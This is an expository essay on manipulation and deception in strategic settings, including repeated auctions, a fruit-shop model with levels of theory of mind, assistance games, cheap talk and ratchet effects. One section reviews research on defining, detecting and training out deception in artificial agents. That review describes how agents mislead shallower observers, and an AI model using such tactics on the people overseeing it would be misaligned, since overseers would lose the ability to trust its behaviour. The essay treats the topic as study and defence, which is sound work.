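Purchases far in the future usually matter less to a buyer than the next one. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies such buyers in online advertising, where a seller may face the same advertiser thousands of times a day. The advertiser can reject early prices that she would happily pay, to get lower ones later. Her "horizon" is the sum of her discount factors, and a buyer with a short horizon can't recover the early losses that manipulation requires. The same sum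 can replace $n$ here. If each purchase matters half as much to the buyer as the one before it, an endless series counts as only two purchases. Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer doesn't discount at all, the seller can lose revenue in proportion to the number of rounds under any pricing algorithm he announces, compared with what he would earn from a truthful buyer.

With three or more purchases, some apple lovers also start to bluff, in the opposite direction. For example, a buyer with $d = 2$ and $r = 6$ who takes the apple gets 4 on the walk and then 1 from each of three apples at a price of 5, for a total of 7. If she instead walks 8 steps to an orange she doesn't much want, she loses 4, but the seller concludes that she has little taste for apples and sells them to her for 2. Three apples at that price earn her 12, so her total is 8.

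This second trick depends heavily on the seller keeping his word about the price. He expects her to buy oranges, so the first time she buys an apple, he could work out that he was wrong.

### What the buyer needs for this to work

The saving $5-d$ is positive only because the seller uses what he learns to raise the price. If he used it to lower the price, the buyer could still influence him but would have no reason to mislead him. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues say more generally that the capacity to interfere with another agent's decisions is necessary but not sufficient for manipulation.

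For the bluff to work, the seller also has to act on what he sees. Suppose he does so with probability $q$ and otherwise charges 5 for everything. The expected saving shrinks to $q(5-d)$, and the buyer with $d = 2$ and $r = 1$ stops bluffing once $q$ falls below two-thirds. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) finds similar behaviour by sellers in a model of personalised pricing. Two friends who both want a new product may avoid discussing it on social media, so that the seller can't infer from one friend's purchase that the other would also pay a high price. In response, the seller sometimes charges everyone the same, which weakens the incentive to hide.

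Then there is the cost of the false signal. In the fruit shop it is $2(d-r)$, which is small for a buyer who barely prefers the orange trip. In other markets it can be small for nearly everyone. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider a seller who searches for a buyer's value by repeatedly halving the range. Say the good is worth 0.9 to her and he starts at 0.5. If she refuses once, he drops to 0.25, already less than half of what she would pay. Their remedy is to offer a rejected price again for several rounds before lowering it. A buyer who values the good at $v$ will then reject a price $p$ only if

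$$v - p < \frac{\gamma^s}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^s)}\,(\delta^- + \gamma\,\delta^+)$$

where $\gamma$ is her discount factor, $s$ is the number of rounds for which the seller offers the price, $\delta^-$ is the furthest the price can fall after a rejection and $\delta^+$ is the rise after an acceptance. As in the fruit shop, what she gives up now is on the left and what the price movement could be worth to her is on the right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the fraction is 2 if he offers the price once and about 0.065 if he offers it five times, so lying soon stops being worthwhile except over trivial amounts.

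A seller can also reduce what the buyer stands to gain later by lying. One algorithm by Amin and colleagues tests each possible price for a while and then charges whichever earned most. The buyer has a reason to lie only during the tests. The longer the tests last, the more she has to forgo by lying and the less time she has left to enjoy the low price.

### Sellers who expect the bluff, and buyers who expect that

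A level 2 seller knows that some orange lovers take the apple. Let $t$ be the value of $r$ above which a seller expects the buyer to take the apple. For a level 0 seller, $t$ is $d$.

His price after an apple is still 5, for any $t$ below 5. After an orange he charges $10-t$, because only buyers who value oranges at least that much would have gone. A buyer who prefers oranges gets $5-d$ in total if she takes the apple, and $(d-r)+(t-r)$ if she walks to the orange and $r$ is no higher than $t$. These are equal at

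$$r = d - 2.5 + \frac{t}{2}$$

which is her new threshold. The next seller up puts it into his own calculation, and so on.

With the apple 3 steps away, the level −1 buyer's threshold is 3, the level 1 buyer's is 2 and the level 3 buyer's is 1.5. Each round halves the remaining gap to 1, so the next thresholds are 1.25 and 1.125. If the seller lowers $t$ by 1, the orange becomes 1 more expensive, but a buyer's sacrifice grows by 2 for every unit by which her $r$ is lower, so the threshold moves only half as far.

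The recursion resembles the textbook one for the number-guessing game in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026). *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) notes that this kind of play may approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy, as the levels rise. The limit in the fruit shop is also an equilibrium, because if every buyer uses a threshold of 1 and the seller expects this, neither has a reason to change.

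This supports the suggestion by Alon and colleagues that the benefits of higher levels flatten out. The first strategic buyer moves the threshold by 1, and the next moves it by only half that. The progression is less smooth when the apple is 2 steps away. The thresholds are then 2, 0.5 and −0.25, and the negative threshold means that every level 3 buyer takes the apple. A level 4 seller would then expect nobody to walk to the orange, and if somebody did, he couldn't use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs. The softmax noise in the full model avoids this problem by giving every choice some chance of happening.

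### How much suspicion recovers

With the apple 2 steps away and tastes spread evenly from 0 to 10, the averages per visit are as follows.

| Buyer | Seller | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 5.15 | 5.525 | 10.675 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 5.225 | 5.45 | 10.675 |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Any | Ignores the walk | 5 | 5.9 | 10.9 |

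The first revenue figure, 5.60, is the average per buyer when 80% take the apple and later pay 5, and 20% walk to the orange and pay 8. When buyers bluff, only 5% walk to the orange, so the seller's average revenue falls by 0.45 to 5.15.

A suspicious seller recovers 0.075, a sixth of what he lost, by charging 9.5 instead of 8 after an open walk. Bluffers still pay 5, so all of the extra money comes from the 5% of buyers who were still showing him what they wanted. The level 3 buyer anticipates this and stops showing him anything.

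At that point the seller earns no more than if he had never watched, while buyers are 0.4 worse off because they keep eating fruit they don't like. Economists have found similar losses in repeated sales, where buyers hold back because buying today raises tomorrow's price. In the model in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021), this "ratchet effect" removes the seller's gains from adjusting prices over time.

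The seller could earn more by charging less. If he charged 7 after an open walk, and buyers knew he would, everyone with $r$ below 1 would walk to the orange and he would earn 5.2 on average. But once such a buyer has walked there, he knows she would pay at least 9, so he has a reason to charge more than 7.

How much revenue the seller recovers by being suspicious depends a lot on the distance. With the apple at 3 steps, the first three revenues are 5.6, 5.4 and 5.6, so the level 2 seller gets back everything he lost. More honest walkers are left (20% of buyers), and each pays 8 instead of 7. Buyers as a group are 0.1 worse off than if none of them had bluffed and the seller had been trusting. The bluffers still gain, but the honest walkers lose twice as much in total. Lin and colleagues report a similar result in their model, where only buyers with a high preference manipulate, and doing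 so can leave them worse off. The effect on the seller's revenue in that model is slight.

### What depends on the pricing rule

A seller who prices the chosen fruit by its own revenue ignores what he earns when the buyer switches to the other one. If he counted both, he would charge $5 + d/4$ for the apple after she takes it and $5 - d/4$ for the orange. The buyer would then gain more by bluffing. With $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, she would get the orange for 4.5 and end up with 3.5.

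The first three revenues at 2 steps would be 5.65, 5.04 and 5.12, so suspicion would still recover little. At 3 steps it would recover about two-thirds of the loss rather than all of it. The thresholds would still converge, but each round would leave three-eighths of the gap instead of half, and at 3 steps they would approach 0.8. The exact halving and the full recovery therefore depend on the convention. The trade-off between a one-off sacrifice and a lasting price cut does not depend on it, and neither does the waste, which comes from the walk.

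The other rules matter more. Because the buyer can't leave empty-handed and the two prices add up to 10, the seller in the table earns at least 5 on average, however badly he is fooled. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) covers a case without that guarantee. A seller offers the same buyer a good twice, and a buyer who wants to look uninterested has to turn down the first offer. With buyers' values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller who adapts his second price earns 0.571 in total if all buyers are naive. If they all plan ahead, he earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 he would get by charging the same price both times.

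## How manipulation differs from honest information exchange

In all of these cases, the seller uses what he learns to charge the buyer more. Now suppose he is replaced by a helper who wants only what is best for her. The apple is still 2 steps away and the orange 8, but after watching her walk, the helper gives her a second fruit for free, whichever one he thinks she prefers.

### Paying to be understood

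A level −1 buyer still walks to the orange only if $r$, the value of apples to her, is less than 2. If $r$ is 3, she likes oranges more than twice as much as apples, but she takes the apple because the orange is too far away. A level 0 helper concludes that she probably prefers apples and gives her another. He makes this mistake with every buyer whose $r$ is between 2 and 5, which is 30% of buyers if tastes are spread evenly.

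A level 1 buyer can see the mistake coming. With $r = 3$, her options are:

| | Takes the apple | Walks to the orange |
|---|---|---|
| Free fruit minus walk | 3 − 2 = 1 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| Fruit from the helper | 3 | 7 |
| Buyer's total | 4 | 6 |

She gives up 2 on the walk and gets a gift worth 4 more. For any $r$ between $d$ and 5, the long walk pays when

$$10 - 2r > 2(r - d)$$

or equivalently when $r$ is below $(5 + d)/2$, which is 3.5 here. A naive buyer switches fruit at 2, and a buyer who is misleading a level 0 seller switches at 0.5. With noise-free choices, the walk carries about 0.93 bits about the buyer's taste when she wants the helper to understand her, 0.72 bits when she is naive and 0.29 bits when she is misleading the seller.

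Both level 1 buyers predict how someone will interpret their walk, and both accept a worse walk to get a better response. Strategic behaviour is therefore not necessarily manipulative. An observer who noticed only that a buyer had walked somewhere odd couldn't tell whether she was being honest or manipulative.

Bluffing the seller left buyer and seller with less between them, but teaching the helper raises the total. Averaged over all tastes, level 1 buyers lose 0.225 units on the walk to the helper's shop and gain 0.675 from better gifts, which raises their total from 10 to 10.45. A helper who already knew their tastes would raise it to 10.9, so teaching recovers half of the loss from misunderstanding.

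The buyer with $r = 3$ leaves the level 0 helper with a false belief. He thinks that only buyers with $r$ below 2 walk to the orange, so he underestimates how much she likes apples. This doesn't matter to either of them, because he only has to choose the right fruit. A level 2 helper avoids this mistake because he expects every buyer with $r$ below 3.5 to walk. He also learns more when a buyer takes the apple, because many buyers who prefer oranges would have walked to show him. He puts the probability that she prefers apples at 77%, compared with 62.5% for a level 0 helper. A level 2 seller, however, learns less than a level 0 seller when a buyer takes the apple.

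After that, nothing changes at higher levels. The level 2 helper gives the same gifts as the level 0 helper, so a level 3 buyer has no reason to behave differently from a level 1 buyer.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this kind of situation in a general form. In its game, now often called an assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot as well as to collect reward.

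In one navigation example, an expert drives straight to the place with the highest reward, and the watching robot learns little besides where that place is. An instructive demonstration visits several good places, which gives the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the human may accept a lower reward if this gives the robot more information. It adds that teaching well can be harder than performing well, because the teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

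People can, to some extent, make their behavior more informative to someone learning from it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes work comparing demonstrations by people who were just doing a task with demonstrations by people who were showing someone how to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can benefit from the teaching demonstrations even if their assumptions about the teacher don't change.

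A better learner would expect to be taught. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) compares such a robot to a pragmatic listener, who interprets a remark by asking why the speaker chose it. If a host says that some guests have left, most people conclude that others are still there, because otherwise he would have said that all of them had. The level 2 helper reasons the same way about a buyer who didn't fetch the orange.

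*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses levels of theory of mind to analyze a human and a robot building something from blocks. If the robot assumes that the human ignores it when choosing her moves, there is a limit to how sure it can become of her goal. If she chooses moves to inform the robot, and the robot expects this, the limit disappears. As the noise in her choices approaches zero, one move is enough for the robot to complete the right structure, even if it initially gave that goal a probability below one third.

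Expecting to be taught also carries a risk. If the level 2 helper meets a level −1 buyer with $r = 3$ who takes the apple because it is close, the helper becomes 77% sure of something false, whereas a less sophisticated helper would be 62.5% sure of it. Over-mentalising can therefore also cause misunderstandings between people who want the same thing.

### When talk is free

The fruit buyer pays for her signals in steps, but words usually cost nothing. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ from his own. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found incorrect statements in the proof,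 repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

In a small example, a patient's pain is between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. The doctor can't see the pain but wants to give a dose equal to it. The patient wants $b$ more than that. Each dislikes a dose in proportion to the square of its distance from the dose they want.

Exact numbers won't work. If the doctor believed them, a patient whose pain was 5 would report $5 + b$, and he would soon stop believing them. But suppose that she can only say "mild" or "severe", and that the doctor takes "mild" to mean anything below a cut-off $c$. He responds with the average of each interval, $c/2$ or $(c + 10)/2$. A patient exactly at the cut-off must find the two doses equally good, so the dose she wants has to be halfway between them:

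$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{c+10}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 5 - 2b$$

With $b = 1$, a patient who reports "mild" pain, meaning below 3, gets a dose of 1.5, while one who reports "severe" pain gets 6.5. A patient whose pain is 2 would like a dose of 3. She tells the truth because 1.5 is much closer to what she wants than 6.5 is. The doctor can believe such reports because the categories are so coarse that a patient who exaggerated would get far more than she wants.

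The more their interests diverge, the less the patient can credibly say:

| Extra dose she wants ($b$) | Most words they can use | Cut-offs | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | Six, from 0.2 to 7.4 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 and 4.7 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | None | 0 |

Crawford and Sobel prove a general version of this, under some further assumptions. If the speaker and listener settle on the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better the more similar their preferences are. But there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them.

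The patient also loses from her own temptation to exaggerate. With $b = 1$, her average squared error is about 4.1. If the doctor could see her pain, she would always get 1 unit less than she wanted, for a squared error of 1. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) makes the point that in a broad class of these games, a speaker who doesn't yet know the facts would prefer a fully informed listener to any of the equilibria.

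Each person in this example correctly understands how the other behaves. The doctor knows that "severe" covers everything from 3 to 10. Information is lost because their interests conflict, even though they reason equally deeply.

### Hiding, misleading and selecting the truth

Manipulation means shaping another agent's beliefs so that its actions benefit the manipulator and harm the agent itself. A manipulator can do this by concealing a preference or creating a false belief about it, and can do it while saying only true things. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that economists have mostly studied two extremes: cheap talk, and games in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In the second kind, speakers still have plenty of freedom to choose which truths to share.

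Suppose a house has ten features worth commenting on. A keen buyer likes seven of them, and a lukewarm buyer likes three. The seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to be either kind. He asks her for three comments and assumes she picks the features at random. On that assumption, a lukewarm buyer is 35 times as likely as a keen one to make three complaints, so if she makes three, his probability that she is keen falls from 50% to under 3%. But a keen buyer also dislikes three features and can choose to comment only on those. If buyers of both kinds always complain, the complaints carry no information, and a seller who knew this would stay at 50%.

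Mutual information is zero here, just as it would be if the buyer had said nothing, so it can't show that the seller has been misled. Showing that requires comparing his belief with the truth. One way is to take $-\log_2$ of the probability he gives to the true answer, which is the KL divergence from the truth to his belief. This is 1 bit before the buyer speaks. Afterwards, it rises to 5.2 bits if she is keen and falls almost to zero if she is lukewarm. The average over both kinds of buyer is 2.6 bits, which is worse than if he had ignored her.

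This measure requires knowing what the buyer wants and what the seller believes, which an outside observer often doesn't know. Even a perfect measurement of false belief wouldn't identify manipulation. The fruit buyer who walks to the orange to inform a level 0 helper gives him a false belief about how much she likes apples, even though her policy increases mutual information. The divergence between the expected and actual policy, which Alon and colleagues used for the seller's error, would also flag her. None of these quantities includes anyone's payoff, so they can't be used to distinguish manipulation from honest teaching.

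*Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) sorts deceptions by how they interfere with information. "Degradation" hides a signal in noise or makes it blend into the background. "Corruption" replaces a true message with a false one that looks similar. "Denial" blocks the victim's means of observing, as when a card player sits in front of a bright window so that nobody can read his face. "Subversion" changes how the victim processes what he sees, and the paper's example is political spin.

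In the fruit shop, taking the nearby apple is closest to degradation, because most buyers do it anyway. Walking to an orange to look like an orange lover is corruption. A buyer who paid to shop behind a curtain would be using denial. This classification of methods is useful, but it doesn't fit well with the same paper's definition of deception as aiming to create or maintain a false belief. Someone facing a curtain knows that he can't see, so he is uncertain but needn't believe anything false.

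Kopp and colleagues also say that a deceiver may or may not intend to disadvantage the victim, so their definition covers more than manipulation. In their simulation of a population playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, deceivers' survival depended heavily on how much payoff they gave up to deceive. Whether a bluff is profitable in the fruit shop likewise depends heavily on what the bluffer gives up to make it.

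### Four conditions for deception

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues bring payoffs into the definition. They give four necessary conditions for a policy to be deceptive:

1. The deceiver gains. The policy is worth at least as much to it as any other, including honesty.
2. The victim has a false belief. For some period it gives a wrong description of the deceiver at least as much probability as the true one.
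3. The victim acts on that belief in a way that is worse for it and better for the deceiver. Alon and colleagues call this loss regret.
4. The deceiver reasons at a higher level than the victim.

The buyer who exaggerates for the helper satisfies the first, second and fourth conditions: she gains, the helper is wrong about her taste, and she is at level 1 while he is at level 0. She would count as a deceiver if the regret condition were also met. The false-belief condition is weak because "at least as much" includes a tie, so a seller who thinks all tastes are equally likely satisfies it before the buyer does anything.

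A lot therefore depends on regret, and it is hard to measure. Alon and colleagues compare what the victim earned with what he would have earned if he had been able to reason deeply enough to see through the bluff. In the noise-free fruit shop, a level 0 seller who sees an orange lover take the apple charges 5. But a level 2 seller who sees her take it also charges 5, because that is still his best price given everyone who might have done so. Measured against him, the level 0 seller has no regret, although the bluff cost him 3 compared with a sincere walk. (If sellers count the revenue from both fruits, the deeper seller does better by about 0.4, and the bluff costs the level 0 seller 3.5.)

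Since a victim can't calculate what a version of himself that reasons more deeply would do, Alon and colleagues also suggest a practical substitute, which is his actual reward minus the reward he expected. This is zero too, because with both fruits priced at 5, the seller expects to earn 5 and does. To measure his loss, regret would have to compare his earnings with those of a seller who knew the buyer's taste, or with what he would have earned if the buyer hadn't bluffed. The substitute should work better in repeated games, where a victim can keep expecting good offers that don't arrive.

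Alon and colleagues apply the word "deceptive" more broadly than their own conditions allow. Their example is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. A level −1 proposer remembers which offers failed and offers more. A level 0 responder works this out and refuses offers until the proposer won't raise them any further. They call this deceptive, arguing that it plants "false-beliefs" in the proposer's "mind" (both quotation marks are theirs).

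But the second condition concerns the probabilities a victim assigns to different kinds of opponent, and this proposer assigns none. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the offers worth making. It is also right that low offers will fail, because the responder does refuse them. This looks more like hard bargaining or animal training than deception. The responder is still exploiting a predictable opponent, which suggests that a victim doesn't need beliefs about the exploiter to be exploited.

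The depth condition has the opposite problem, since it excludes deception between people who reason equally deeply. Two equally skilled poker players can still bluff each other. Each knows roughly how often the other bluffs, but not whether the other is bluffing now, because each has private information about their own cards. Alon and colleagues include the condition because a deception can't last if the victim becomes aware of it, and in their framework a shallow victim can't become aware of it by reasoning about the opponent. That is a good reason to expect a depth advantage to help, but it doesn't make the advantage necessary.

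Having a deeper theory of mind than the listener can also hinder a manipulator. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) presents a logic in which each agent can follow only a limited number of changes of perspective, so some lies are beyond the listener's understanding. If a buyer falsely claims to know what a rival bidder thinks the seller believes about her, a seller who can't follow the claim may not form the belief she wanted him to have.

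### Rival definitions

Ward and colleagues define deception through behaviour rather than levels, as summarised in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Deception means intentionally causing another agent's decision when that agent has a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share.

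One example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating.

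A weak signaller who defends counts as a deceiver under this definition. The target mistakenly acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong. The signaller intends this outcome, because it would retreat if the target were certain not to attack. Yet the target understands the signaller's strategy perfectly and accepts that it will be wrong one time in ten. It was already 90% sure that the signaller was strong, and defending kept the target from learning more, so the deception here is concealment by pooling.

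Sobel distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which the other accounts combine. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to a better decision. By these definitions, the fruit buyer can't lie, because a walk has no accepted meaning, but she can deceive. A seller whose inflated claims everyone discounts is lying without deceiving anyone.

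In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of something true or raises the probability of something false. He counts misinformation as deception if it is systematic and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The sender doesn't need to intend this, so fireflies that imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males who respond count as deceivers.

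These accounts disagree about cases that a moment ago looked simple:

| Case | Alon and colleagues | Ward and colleagues | Sobel | Skyrms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orange lover takes the apple to fool a level 0 seller | Deceptive only if his loss counts as regret | Deceptive | Deceptive and damaging | Deceptive |
| A buyer with $r = 3$ walks to the orange to inform a level 0 helper | Not deceptive (no regret) | Deceptive about how little she likes apples | Deceptive but not damaging | Not deceptive (he loses nothing) |
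| A weak signaller defends against a target that knows its strategy | Not deceptive (equal depth) | Deceptive | Deceptive and damaging | Not deceptive (the target's belief doesn't move) |

Sobel's combination of deception and damage comes closest to manipulation as defined above, but it leaves out the manipulator's gain. It classifies the helper correctly and allows for deception between equals. Sobel also proves that in an equilibrium where both sides have the same payoffs, the speaker's messages never damage the listener.

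Judging a message by how the listener would have interpreted the alternatives has one odd consequence. If a level 2 seller expects every buyer with $r$ above 0.5 to take the apple, a buyer with $r = 1$ who takes it no longer deceives him. Had she walked to the orange, he would have inferred that her $r$ was below 0.5 and charged 9.5 for it. The orange is worth only 9 to her, so she would have bought the apple for 0.5 instead. Given his suspicion, hiding her preference is better for both of them, although he would earn more if buyers were sincere and he believed them.

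The disagreement over theory of mind matters more for explaining the buyer's behaviour. Sobel, like Alon and colleagues, requires a deceiver to have a model of how the audience interprets its behaviour. Skyrms doesn't, and Ward and colleagues ask only how an agent would adapt if circumstances changed. A buyer who had learned from a hundred visits that choosing apples leads to cheap oranges would be deceptive according to both Skyrms and Ward and colleagues. It seems better to treat theory of mind as one way of finding a profitable deception and leave it out of the definition.

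Anyone who wants to discourage manipulation also has to decide whether to penalize false statements or misleading the listener. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study a speaker who incurs one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for misleading the listener. A speaker can do either without the other. If patients usually add 2 to their pain scores and the doctor subtracts 2, the inflated scores mislead nobody, but when an honest patient says 5, the doctor wrongly concludes that her pain is a 3.

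In this model, language is imperfect; for example, a candidate's grades may not quite match her ability. A larger penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration but makes speakers pass on more of the language's flaws, so listeners learn less. A larger penalty for misleading people increases exaggeration, which listeners can predict and correct for, but speakers pass on fewer of the language's flaws, so listeners learn more. Another approach is to use mechanisms that make honesty the speaker's best choice.

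A cruder approach is to stop an agent from caring about its influence on others. Sahbane and colleagues tried this by training the signaller as though its action couldn't affect the target. In the war game, this made the signaller honest. In a second game, the agent knows a number that another player has to guess. The agent usually does best when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. It can earn reward only by influencing the other player, so it learned nothing when trained as though it had no influence.

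They had more success with a method that checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. An agent trained this way learned to report the number honestly every time. The check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible only in games this small, and it assumes that the other player's strategy is fixed. It also uses Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, so it would reject the policy of the buyer who walks to the orange to help a level 0 helper understand her.

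## Economic theory: buyers and sellers who both expect strategic behaviour

In the fruit shop, one side always underestimates how strategically the other is thinking. The level 1 buyer gains from a seller who misreads her, and the level 2 seller doesn't anticipate the level 3 buyer. Economists usually rule out this gap by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can against what the other side actually does and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A seller in equilibrium can still be wrong about a particular buyer, but he isn't wrong about buyers on average. Even under this assumption, a good deal of hiding remains.

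### The ratchet effect

Factory managers in planned economies held back output because they knew that a good year would raise the next year's target, which is another case of the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models it with a planner who can't commit to how he will revise his terms.

In an example of their model with invented numbers, the planner pays 10 for every tonne above a quota of 5. Making $y$ tonnes costs an unproductive factory $y^2/2$ and a productive one $y^2/4$. The unproductive factory does best by making 10 tonnes, which just covers its costs. The productive factory does best with 20 tonnes, which earns it 150 and costs it 100. But then the planner knows that it is productive, and next year he can raise the quota to 10, which leaves it with no profit. If it makes only 10 tonnes this year and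 he takes it for an unproductive factory, the quota stays at 5.

| Productive factory | Profit this year | Profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 20 tonnes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes 10 tonnes | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Hiding pays if next year matters to the factory more than half as much as this year.

So far the planner has been as trusting as a level 0 seller. If he knows that every productive factory hides, he learns nothing from low output and offers worse terms. Suppose half the factories are productive, a tonne is worth 20 to society and each unit of money he pays costs society 2. His best bonus is then about 8.6 per tonne, and a productive factory that has hidden earns about 37 next year instead of 50. It now always hides only if it values next year more than about 68% as much as this year. Between 50% and 68%, it hides some of the time, just often enough that it does equally well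 whether it hides or not.

Freixas and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Let $C$ be what a productive factory loses this year by hiding, $\delta$ the weight it puts on next year, and $\pi(\nu)$ its profit next year if the planner thinks it is unproductive with probability $\nu$. If the planner's initial probability is $\nu_1$, productive factories all hide when $C \le \delta\,\pi(\nu_1)$ and all reveal themselves when $C \ge \delta\,\pi(1)$. The fruit buyer makes the same kind of comparison between her walk and her later saving, but the factory's gain from hiding depends on how many other factories hide.

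The planner can respond by paying a higher bonus this year, which usually makes it more expensive to hold back. Freixas and colleagues show that when it does, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be without a second year.

Paying more doesn't work well when factories are similar. If the productive factory is only 10% more productive than the other, hiding costs it about 0.45 this year and can earn it 5 next year. As the difference in productivity shrinks, the cost falls with the square of the difference, while the gain falls only in proportion to it. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) finds that in its model no first-period scheme gets everyone to reveal their ability, and that the ratchet effect leads to a lot of pooling.

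### Sellers who can't promise a price

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies the same problem in a long relationship between a buyer and a seller. Suppose the buyer rents something from the seller every month. It is worth either 10 or 4 a month to her, and she gives each month 80% of the weight of the one before.

With two months left, he could try to find out which kind of buyer she is by asking for more than 4. If she accepts, he knows that it is worth 10 to her and charges 10 next month. If she refuses, he charges 4 next month. A high-value buyer who refuses would save 6 next month, which is worth 4.8 to her now, so she accepts any price up to 5.2. With three months left, refusing would get her two months at 4, and that saving is worth 8.64 to her now, so she would accept only a price of 1.36 or less. But a low-value buyer would also accept that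 price, so the seller would learn nothing from it.

This is why a seller can learn so little from a long relationship. As Taylor, an economist at Duke University, summarises the result, a seller with a long horizon generally has to charge a low price and learns nothing until near the end. Hart and Tirole also consider long-term contracts, which aren't enough to remove the problem if both sides know they may renegotiate them later.

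### Prices based on purchase history

Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, consider an online shop that sells the same product to each customer twice and uses a cookie, a small file in the customer's browser, to record whether she bought it the first time. Suppose that 30% of customers value the product at 10 and the rest value it at 4. The shop's best fixed price is 4, which earns it 8 per customer over two visits.

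If customers are naive, the shop can earn more than it would with a fixed price by asking for 10 on the first visit. High-value customers pay 10 twice. Everyone else refuses, and the shop offers them a price of 4 on the second visit. It earns 8.8 per customer on average. If customers are strategic, high-value customers also refuse the first offer, because they expect to get the price of 4 on the second visit. Everyone then buys once at 4, and the shop earns half of what it would have earned with a fixed price. In this example, using purchase histories is worthwhile only if at least about 83% of high-value customers are naive.

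Naive customers also make strategic ones worse off. With a fixed price of 4, a strategic high-value customer gains 12 over the two visits. If the shop uses purchase histories, she gains only 6, because she has to go without the product once to get the low price.

Suppose the shop could announce all its prices in advance and customers trusted it to keep to them. With strategic customers, the most profitable way to treat the two groups differently would be to sell two units to each high-value customer for 14 in total and one unit to each of the others for 4. This would earn 7 per customer on average, exactly halfway between the 6 from always charging 10 and the 8 from always charging 4, so it can't earn more than the better of those two fixed prices. Acquisti and Varian prove that the same is true for any such pair of values and any mix of customers.

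They find this result "somewhat disconcerting", since companies have spent many millions on tracking systems. One explanation is that many customers are naive. Another is that the shop can use what it knows about customers to offer services they want, such as recommendations or one-click ordering. If these services raise the value of the second purchase to 15 for high-value customers and leave it at 4 for the others, the shop can charge 4 on the first visit and 15 on the second. It then earns 8.5 per customer, compared with 8 from selling to everyone at 4 on both visits. But the plan fails if customers can delete the cookie and come back as new customers.

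### When one shop sells its records to another

In September 2000, Amazon charged customers different prices for the same DVDs depending on what they had bought before. After complaints, it apologised and refunded 6,896 people. Taylor (2004) gives this example in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*, then asks what happens if one shop can sell another a list of who bought its product.

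In his model, people who value the first shop's product highly are more likely to value the second shop's highly too. Suppose each of 100 customers values each product at either 10 or 4. Of these, 41 value both at 10, 41 value both at 4, 9 value only the first at 10, and 9 value only the second at 10. Without a list, each shop charges 10 and earns 500.

If the second shop has the list and customers are naive, it charges 10 to the 50 people who bought the first product and 4 to the 50 who didn't. In the first group 41 buy, and in the second all 50 do, so the shop earns 610. This makes the list worth 110, and Taylor assumes that the first shop can charge its full value. To make the list valuable, the first shop may even set a higher price than would be best for its own sales, because the second shop learns nothing about customers from a price that everyone accepts.

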